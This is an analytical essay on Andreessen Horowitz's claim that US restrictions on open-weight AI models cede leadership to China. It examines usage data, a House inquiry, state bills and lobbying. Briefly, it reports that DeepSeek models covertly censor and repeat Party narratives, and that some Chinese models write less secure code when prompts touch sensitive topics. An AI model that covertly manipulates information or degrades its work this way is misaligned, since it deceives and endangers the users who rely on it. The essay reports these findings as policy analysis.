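# Andreessen Horowitz's argument that restricting open AI models hands leadership to China

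## What Andreessen Horowitz argues, from 2023 to 2026

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Since 2023, its partners and policy staff have argued against American rules on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Their main argument now is that if the United States restricts its own open models, the world's developers will build on Chinese ones and China will lead in AI.

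An open model (or open-weight model) is one whose developer publishes its weights. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* describes weights as the core of a model, the billions or even trillions of numbers that represent what it learned from its training data. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a new purpose and strip out its safeguards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can use it only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. a16z mostly writes "open source", which in ordinary software means that anyone may use, study, modify and share the code. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the firm's fullest statement of its case, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) concede in a footnote that published weights alone may not meet that standard, and they use "open"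 for the whole range.

Governments can restrict the release of open models by banning, licensing or burdening the publication of weights. They can also restrict use by stopping companies or agencies from running certain models, such as Chinese ones. a16z's argument concerns restrictions on release. A rule that kept Chinese models out of federal offices would not limit what American developers could publish, so it has to be argued separately.

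### The firm's stake

a16z has money on both sides of the divide between open and closed models. In a filing on federal science policy, a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm disclosed that it is a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Its holdings include Mistral, the French developer of open language models, and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models, but also OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed. Andreessen himself disclosed a seat on the board of Meta, the company behind the open Llama models, in an interview that TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI Product Strategy, Open Source Risks, Apple's Innovator's Dilemma* (2025) summarized. The firm also has unusual access. Top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call its chief lobbyist before anyone else outside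 government when they weigh moves on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's 2023 essay, objected that Andreessen denounces the motives of AI's critics without once examining his own, although he makes more money the more AI succeeds. The complaint is fair. Andreessen writes that anyone who draws a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a "Bootlegger", someone who backs regulation for private gain, and an investor with AI holdings has a private interest in the opposite result. But Andreessen also writes that impugning motives is not enough and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, so his own argument should be judged that way too.

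The firm's financial stake is a reason to check its figures and look for what it leaves out, but it doesn't make the argument's premises false. The firm's interests are also mixed, since a ban on open releases would hurt the open developers in its portfolio and shield the closed ones from cheap competition. Organizations without a16z's portfolio have made similar arguments. When the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in early 2025, Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centered AI, and two other Stanford centers put open innovation first among their four priorities, as "a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, devoted a chapter of IFP (2025) to American leadership in open-source AI.

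### The 2023 essay

"Why AI Will Save the World", the essay by Andreessen that a16z published in June 2023, contains both halves of the present argument, but Andreessen does not connect them.

In most of the essay, Andreessen responds to five fears about AI. He rejects four of them (that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality) and accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. He argues that a ban wouldn't solve this because AI is only "math and code", free courses teach anyone to build it, and open-source versions multiply by the day. He says stopping the spread would take a police state, and he would rather enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defense. Andreessen turns to China only after this, saying that it sees AI as a tool of authoritarian control and intends to export it. He calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest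 risk of AI".

The essay closes with a five-item plan that covers open source and China separately. In the third item of the copy that Jacobs annotated, Andreessen argues that open source should face "no regulatory barriers" because it helps students everywhere learn to build AI and makes the technology available to people without money. He accepts that open source may not beat the companies. In the fifth item, which is about China, he wants the private sector, scientists and government to drive American and Western AI to global dominance. He does not mention open models in that item, and he does not write anywhere in the essay that restricting open source would help China.

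Andreessen already makes part of the later argument in 2023, though. If AI spreads like air whatever any government does, an American rule can stop Americans from publishing models without stopping anyone else from getting them. He uses this point to argue that bans are futile. If a foreign competitor is ready to publish, the same ban also puts the United States at a disadvantage.

By the summer of 2023, Andreessen was raising China in discussions of AI in Washington. Mollman (2023) reported his remark that two conversations about AI with the same policymaker "go very differently" depending on whether China comes up. He still treated open source as part of a separate dispute with large technology companies. In the same month, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that big firms were lobbying for rules to protect themselves against startups and, worse, against open source. By 2024 he was connecting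 the two subjects. *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, a Conversations with Tyler interview from the firm's own summit, lists the importance of open source for national security among its topics.

### DeepSeek R1 and the Sputnik comparison

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. A few days later, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post on X. He was referring to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, surprising Americans who had assumed they were ahead. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and put new money into science education.

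*DeepSeek*, a discussion between two a16z partners, lists several reasons R1 prompted the comparison (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025): it rivaled the leading models, it came under the MIT license (which lets anyone use and alter the model, even commercially), it showed its reasoning, it had an "alleged" cost of $5.6 million, and its maker belonged to a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek had published that cost for V3, the model on which it built R1, and the figure covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

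Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress gave reasons to doubt the Sputnik comparison in his 2025 testimony to the House science committee. He said V3 was impressively efficient but close to the trend of all developers getting more from each dollar. DeepSeek also used chips from the American company Nvidia and drew its core methods from American work, which Fist thinks gives Washington leverage. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did not depend on an American supplier for its rocket. American engineers could also download R1 and run it on their own servers the day it came out, but they had no such access to Sputnik's technology.

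The best reply is that the Sputnik comparison was about surprise, not cost. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street told the same committee that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier he had testified that American developers were firmly in the lead and did not yet have to worry about a surprise of this kind. A model can follow the trend line and still shock people if hardly anyone expected a Chinese company to build it. The original Sputnik fits this reading fairly well, since the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

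So the comparison fits the surprise but not the technology. Neither point helps establish whether American policy had anything to do with DeepSeek's success, which is the question that matters most for a16z.

### What the firm told the White House

Seven weeks after R1's release, a16z answered the request for ideas from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). NITRD, the federal office that ran the request with OSTP, has posted 10,068 responses. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarized the firm's submission under three "pillars".

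The first proposal is a policy framework that makes American competitiveness the top priority and has the federal government, not the states, regulate the national market for AI models. The second is to regulate harms rather than model development, by enforcing existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and fraud and filling gaps where they appear. The third is for the government to invest in infrastructure and talent, chiefly through a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing power, data and tools for evaluating models.

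Ramaswamy and colleagues discuss open models in one sentence of the summary, near the end of the third pillar, where they argue that the United States should keep supporting these models because they lower barriers to entry and provide transparency. That sentence doesn't mention China. They discuss DeepSeek under the first pillar, where they infer from R1 that the United States risks slowing its own AI developers, and letting rival countries draw level, if it does not put competitiveness first. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company had caught up, but to show that American neglect was the reason, the firm would have to name a rule that had slowed an American developer, and it doesn't name one in the summary.

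The firm did spell out a mechanism in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. It argues that if American developers must spend heavily on complying with a patchwork of state laws, their products will get worse and users will turn to foreign ones, and it cites DeepSeek as proof that the danger is real. This argument is about regulating model developers in general, and would apply just as well if every model in the world were closed. The a16z partner Anjney Midha took a similar view that April, in Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025). He argued that people everywhere will choose American AI so long as it is the best available, just as a billion people in India use WhatsApp. His example doesn't involve openness either, since WhatsApp is a closed product.

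Andreessen Horowitz argued that regulation helps China before it argued that restricting *open* models does, and the shift was not smooth. In its December 2025 science filing, a16z still called open-source AI "a significant U.S. competitive advantage". A month later, in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), an episode of the podcast AI + a16z, partners at the firm warned that China dominated open-source AI, in part because uncertainty about regulation deterred American companies from releasing open models. The two statements can be reconciled if the December one means that openness is a strength America could use, but a reader of the filing alone would not have guessed that America was behind.

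### The April 2026 paper

Two statements in April 2026 completed the argument, and Horowitz's was the blunter. According to a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), a short digest of his view, the Biden administration treated AI as a Manhattan Project for closed models while Chinese developers captured open source. In his view, this handed "cultural dominance" to Chinese weights, whose built-in values will influence what AI systems tell people about Tiananmen Square or free speech.

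Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, made a more careful version of the argument two weeks later. They grant that American closed models may well lead the world, but think the contest is shifting from the best model to the best platform for building models. In their view, startups and researchers will build on open models because they are cheap and easy to modify, and whoever supplies those models will shape the incentives and norms of everything built on them. They call this foundation the "default layer" and argue that China is increasingly supplying it, citing, among other evidence, a figure that 80% of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones.

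Ramaswamy and Perault begin their explanation with the reaction to ChatGPT. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate that bad actors could use open models for biological attacks, and Geoffrey Hinton compared releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Lawmakers proposed licensing schemes, and a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to guard against misuse of their models by others. The proposals they describe from this period did not become law, but they argue that the uncertainty did harm because developers had less reason to choose the open path if it carried an extra risk of regulation. They hedge this claim more than the podcast did, writing that the skepticism "likely cast a shadow" over American open development and that the shadow "played a role" in China's lead.

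On security, Andreessen Horowitz relies on marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing tools make possible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, applied that test in 2024 and concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau also left open weights out of a rule at the end of the Biden administration. Both decisions support the firm's argument, but they were provisional. The bureau wrote that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks, and the models it considered were much weaker than those of late 2026.

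The policy program has two halves, "promote" and "protect". To promote open models, officials should:

- speak up for them in public, and keep doing so, so that developers stop fearing a crackdown;
- open government procurement to them;
- publish the government's own AI tools under open licenses;
- fund open research and build shared computing, including the competitiveness institute from the 2025 submission, for which the December filing proposes about 10,000 advanced chips.

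The procurement advice is not quite consistent. Ramaswamy and Perault ask agencies to consider open tools on equal terms with closed ones, but also say that more developers would release open models if the government signaled a preference for them. The whole list also differs sharply from the 2023 essay, in which Andreessen wrote that AI startups should receive no government assistance.

The "protect" half is closer to his original position. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that lawmakers should punish harmful use and not hold open developers liable for what others do with their models. They oppose both outright bans on open models and what the paper calls "bans in disguise", such as a law that obliges a developer to revoke a license, which an open-source developer cannot do because the license is irrevocable. They also oppose duties that fall hardest on open developers, such as SB 1047's requirement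 of reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions can be traced back to it. They want export rules to keep their customary exemption for open source. They concede that where the law does demand disclosure, the duty should usually fall on whoever did the original training, so the firm no longer quite holds to "no regulatory barriers whatsoever".

### The argument in four premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

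1. Much of the world will build on open models, because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them.
2. Whoever supplies those models gains leadership in AI, through influence over the infrastructure, norms and values of what others build.
3. American restrictions on release, including the mere prospect of them, cut the American supply of open models, and China fills the gap.
4. The security that such restrictions buy is too small to justify the loss.

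Conclusion: the United States should not restrict the release of open models.

The firm's two sets of proposals do not depend equally on these premises. If Chinese companies took the lead in open models for reasons unrelated to American rules, the warning that restrictions hand leadership to China would be much weaker. The case for public computing power and friendly procurement would still hold, because a country that is behind has reason to catch up whatever the cause.

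## Whether wide use of Chinese open models amounts to leadership in AI

The most quoted number in this debate is an estimate by Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to the firm had an "80% chance" of using a Chinese open model. Casado later clarified that the 80% applied only to startups that used open models, which were 20–30% of the total. By his figures, about 16–24% of all the startups pitching to a16z used a Chinese open model, and 70–80% used no open model.

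The applicants are also an unusual sample. They are young companies seeking money from one Silicon Valley firm, and they probably try cheap new tools sooner than a bank or a hospital would.

In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault applied the figure only to developers who build with open tools, as Casado's correction requires, but they extended it from one investor's applicants to developers in general. The same month, a16z went much further in its digest of Horowitz's view, which described DeepSeek as "running inside every major US company and university lab". DeepSeek handled less than 1% of that month's traffic on a large American service that connects businesses to AI models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel can't see models that companies run on their own machines, so DeepSeek's real use was higher, but the claim that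 every major US company ran it was a guess.

### How much people use Chinese models

The easiest way to measure use of open models is to count downloads. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found in 2025 that Chinese models had 17% of downloads over the past year and American ones 15.8%. Together they made up about a third of the total. By early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family alone had passed 700 million downloads. But download counts don't show how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and a single copy can serve millions of customers or sit unused.

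Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a better measure because they track the work models do. a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens for OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open models came close to 30% of the total in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. The study covers only OpenRouter, which handles 1–2% of the world's tokens, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). The same source says OpenRouter leans toward open models because developers who want a closed model usually go straight to the company that makes it.

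Use of open models rose steeply in 2026. The table shows their share on Vercel's gateway. The August figures are from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

heise online (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% by mid-October. In the index for July, Vercel counted only four developers as open-weight: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four are Chinese, so the July figure covers only Chinese models.

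Larger companies adopted open models later. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens at Databricks, which tracks thousands of enterprises, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. That count includes American open models such as Llama and GPT-OSS, so the Chinese share must be somewhat lower. At Vercel, heavy use by a few customers may explain part of the growth, since only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

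Token counts probably also overstate how widely Chinese models are used. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) points out that tokens from different models are not worth the same, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly needs many more of them than OpenAI's Sol to reach the same answer. Vercel found that K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as the previous Kimi model, partly because customers gave it longer jobs. A rising share of tokens can therefore reflect wordier models and longer tasks as well as more customers.

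The first premise of a16z's argument looks right even after generous allowance for these caveats. Readers who missed the correction to the firm's 80% figure in 2025 would have overestimated the use of Chinese models, but by late 2026 Casado's corrected figure of 16–24% may well be too low.

### The House investigation

The fullest account of how American companies use these models is a 50-page congressional report with a classified annex. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published it on November 20, 2026. They had opened the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. Staff collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies and heard briefings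 from each. They also received classified briefings, held closed roundtables and consulted frontier AI developers, some of whom compete with the Chinese models.

The three companies are case studies, which the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they can't tell anyone how common the practice is. They do show what it looks like:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
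- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses to other models almost immediately.

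The chairmen drew five findings from this and other evidence. The first is that Chinese open models are already in wide use but hard to track. The second is that companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, a combination no American open model matches. The other three are that much of the Chinese progress relies on distillation, that Beijing is using open releases to make other countries dependent, and that the risks grow as the models improve. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairmen support the first finding with a figure of 41% for the Chinese share of downloads on the leading repository over the past year. The MIT and Hugging Face study put the share at 17%, but the two counts may use different methods.

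The 12 recommendations fall into five groups. The chairmen want the government to build an American open-weight alternative, find out which models are running where, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and set lasting rules with allies. They propose tracing models with a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would also restrict the use of Chinese models, barring them from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Like a16z, the chairmen want more American open models.

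### Four senses of leadership

Whether wide use of Chinese open models amounts to leadership depends on what leadership means. A country can lead by having the most capable models, supplying the most widely used ones, earning the most money from models, or shaping what others build.

The United States still leads in capability. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that at the start of September closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and open models held the next four. Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House China committee in April, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed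 the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Although one estimate compares open models with closed ones and the other compares Chinese models with American ones, they describe much the same gap because the best open models are Chinese.

That gap seems to be closing. Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* quotes a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that recent Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that in July Kimi K3 beat every rival in a blind test of web interface coding. But American developers keep some of their strongest models private, so public rankings may understate their lead.

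The strongest evidence for Chinese leadership is share of use. Chinese developers clearly lead among open models, and on Vercel's gateway they lead among all models, open and closed. But nobody has comparable figures for the whole world, and traffic from the largest consumer products doesn't pass through gateways. TBPN Digest suggests that the AI summaries in Google's search results may produce more tokens than any other product.

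Revenue shows nearly the opposite pattern. In July Anthropic took 65% of estimated spending on the gateway with 30% of the tokens. Vaughan-Nichols calculates from the August data that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model. These estimates use list prices and leave out companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, whose heavy use of Chinese models earns the Chinese developers nothing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of those developers' business strategies uncertain. Thompson expects America's frontier labs to be fine, partly because "free" weights still cost money to run. One sign of change is that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which sell for more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token, account for the whole rise in open-model spending in July.

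A single company can support two kinds of AI leadership at once. DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. This arrangement can increase the use of Chinese models while an American company keeps the frontier work and most of the money.

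a16z has an answer to the revenue figures. If the contest has moved from the best model to the best platform, as Ramaswamy and Perault argue, then giving the platform away may be the way to win it. Everything then turns on influence, the sense of leadership that is hardest to measure.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes one way that wide use could lead to leadership. Cheap open models spread through China's factories, logistics networks and robots, which generate data from the physical world, and developers use that data to improve their next models. The commission thinks this could give China an advantage that would remain even if American models scored higher on benchmarks. But the process works only if the data gets back to the developer. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba learns little or nothing from the 80,000 daily exchanges.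 This is a reason to worry more about the use of open models inside China than about their use in San Francisco, and American release rules have little influence on how models are used in China.

### Whether values are "baked" into weights

Andreessen and Horowitz think wide use leads to leadership in a different way, through the values that they say are "baked" into a model's weights. Training can instill values, because it adjusts the weights to make some answers more likely than others. If a developer trains a model to avoid discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, everyone who downloads it gets a model that avoids the subject.

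There is evidence that DeepSeek's models censor information and repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, charges that DeepSeek relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The committee exists to counter the Party, so its word alone would not settle the matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center is also part of a government judging a rival's product, but its finding is based on a comparison of models.

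"Baked" is wrong, or at least too strong, in suggesting that nobody can remove the values. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on questions about subjects that China censors and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and reasoned about as well as before, but it had tested its own model and chosen the subjects itself.

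Such retraining can fix only the problems that someone thinks to list. The House chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A company that checked its coding assistant only for propaganda would miss this. The effect may well be an unintended result of training.

Running Chinese open models on American servers keeps customers' data away from China, but it doesn't change the models' weights. Where the models run therefore doesn't settle whether their wide use amounts to leadership in AI.

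How much a model's values matter depends on what it is used for. A tutor or general assistant has many more occasions to discuss Taiwan than a model that summarizes complaints about a rental. Horowitz's worry has become somewhat more plausible for assistants. In July, DeepSeek's share of personal-assistant tokens on Vercel's gateway more than tripled in a month, while Google's fell by more than half.

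The firm's first two premises are slightly at odds. a16z says that developers choose open models because they are easy to change, but also that the original developer's values will persist in what those developers build. Both can be true if developers change only the parts of a model they care about. Chinese influence would then be strongest in the parts nobody examines, which is narrower than the "cultural dominance" Horowitz describes. The tests so far measure only what models write, not whether anyone's opinions change as a result.

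### Switching costs and licences

China's influence would last longer if users could not switch to other models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI creates "structural dependencies" that give Beijing leverage. The House chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment.

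Most of the evidence on switching suggests that a large share of use gives a model's developer very little hold on customers. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and customers do it often. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Among teams with substantial traffic in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. By November, the half-life of a model on the gateway was about six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July.

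A gateway makes switching easy, so its customers are the ones most likely to switch. A company that has retrained a model on its own data, or built a product on top of one as Anysphere did, has more work to redo if it switches. DoorDash's six months is the best figure available for such cases, but it is one company's estimate for one model. The chairmen's point about tracing is stronger, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product, so a buyer may not know there is anything to replace. Huawei's equipment was easier to find than a model embedded this way, although it was much harder to replace.

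Open weights limit a Chinese developer's power over its users. In an open letter that August, Microsoft (2026) argued that they keep customers from becoming locked into a single provider. A company that already has the weights can keep running them even if the developer changes its terms for later versions. Users of closed models lack this protection and can lose access, as happened in 2026 when an export-control suspension took Anthropic's Fable 5 off Vercel's gateway for three weeks.

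The risk is that users could lose access to future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek released R1, yet the open releases have continued. Installed models would still work after a clampdown, but without updates they would soon fall behind, because customers replace their models every few weeks.

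Those customers would then need another model, and the obvious open alternatives are also Chinese. Tunguz, a venture investor who tracks OpenRouter's data, says the lead in open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, then to newer models including Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3. A developer can easily drop any one of these companies and still depend on China for the next good open model. The chairmen found that the best American open model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

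Closed American models limit the damage that losing access to Chinese open models could do. On Vercel's gateway, OpenAI's cheapest model costs a sixth of the average price per token and DeepSeek's cheapest costs a sixteenth, so a business that had to switch from DeepSeek to OpenAI could do so for a little under three times the price. It would lose the ability to run the model on its own servers and alter it freely, which was part of the reason companies like Airbnb chose an open model.

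## Whether American restrictions cause China's lead in open models

No American law bans the release of open models. When a16z blames restrictions for China's lead, it mostly means the threat of them, which it says led some American developers to keep their weights private. Whether that's plausible depends on how serious the threats were, whom they would have affected and what other reasons developers had to keep their weights private.

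### What lawmakers proposed and what became law

| Measure | What it meant for open models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Federal licensing of advanced models, plus export controls | Never became law |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties for developers of the most expensive models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Commerce Department export rule, January 2025 | Controls on powerful closed weights, with published weights exempt | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
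| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal encouragement of open models | Trump administration policy |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Safety disclosures by the largest developers, open or closed | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar disclosures, after amendments | Signed in December 2025, to start in January 2027 |

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an AI framework that would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license from a new oversight body. The framework's export controls could have hurt open developers more than the licensing requirement, because publishing weights exports them to every country at once.

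SB 1047 came closer to becoming law. The final version of state senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

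Wiener amended the bill to address some of the objections from open developers. His amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and made anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining an open model responsible for the result. But the original developer stayed responsible if the retraining cost less, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million. So a16z had a point that SB 1047 would have burdened open developers with risks they couldn't control.

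But hardly any open developer was near the threshold. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model in the summer of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than 40% of the threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3%. An American startup could have built and published a model like V3 without coming under SB 1047.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the following June. Ramaswamy and Perault object that its early versions covered any model deployed even partly in New York, so an open developer anywhere in the world might have had to comply. The version New York's governor signed follows SB 53, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety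 plans and report serious incidents. Neither law exempts open models or stops anyone from publishing weights.

SB 942, a less famous California law, better fits a16z's complaint about "bans in disguise". It requires the largest providers of AI image, video and audio generators to put hidden labels in what their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the license, and a16z gives this kind of requirement as an example of a disguised ban. The legislature postponed the law's start to August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it can't explain why China leads in open language models.

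Federal policy has been friendlier to open models. The January 2025 export rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted all published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. This gave developers who wanted to avoid the rule a reason to publish their weights. Six months later, the AI Action Plan left the choice between open and closed to developers and proposed giving startups and academics easier access to computing power.

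### The firm's campaign

a16z fought SB 1047 with podcasts and letters to lawmakers, and some of its claims about the bill were contested. In July 2024 Wiener wrote an open letter to the firm and to the startup incubator Y Combinator, accusing them of spreading inaccurate statements. One was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. The bill at that point made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so prison was a possible punishment for knowingly lying to the state, but not for failing to foresee misuse. The legislature removed the perjury clause in August.

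Since then the firm has pressed for a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a narrower draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At the end of September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs.

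Andreessen and Horowitz have also spent heavily on elections. Each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A New York Times analysis, reposted in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), put all midterm donations by the two men and their firm at $115.3 million by late August, more than any other donor on its list. That total includes money meant to influence cryptocurrency rules. The 20 biggest donors' combined giving had risen from $1.2 billion to about $2 billion by early November, according to *Midterms* (Zdun and Schleifer, 2026), so the total for Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm may also have grown.

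Leading the Future's largest fight was against Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. It spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The industry gave more in total than it spent on candidates. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, which favors limits on such money,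 counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides.

Very little of this was specifically about open models. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, which would help closed developers too. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is among its biggest donors.

### How a threat could deter a release

Ramaswamy and Perault's argument about regulatory risk amounts to a simple rule. A developer publishes its weights if:

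*value of publishing − (probability of restriction × cost of restriction) > value of staying closed*

The cost here is only the extra burden on an open developer, since closed developers face regulation as well.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three developers each see a 10% chance of a restriction that would cost them $50 million. That risk lowers the expected value of publishing a model by $5 million for each developer.

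| Invented developer | Value of publishing | Same, after the threat | Value of staying closed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker whose free models help sell its chips | $100 million | $95 million | $60 million | Publishes either way |
| Startup with two workable business plans | $32 million | $27 million | $30 million | Publishes only without the threat |
| Frontier lab that sells access to its model | $40 million | $35 million | $500 million | Stays closed either way |

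The threat of restriction changes only the startup's decision, because publishing was worth just $2 million more to it than staying closed. The chipmaker would still publish unless it thought the chance of restriction was above 80%. Even without the threat, publishing would be worth $460 million less to the frontier lab than staying closed.

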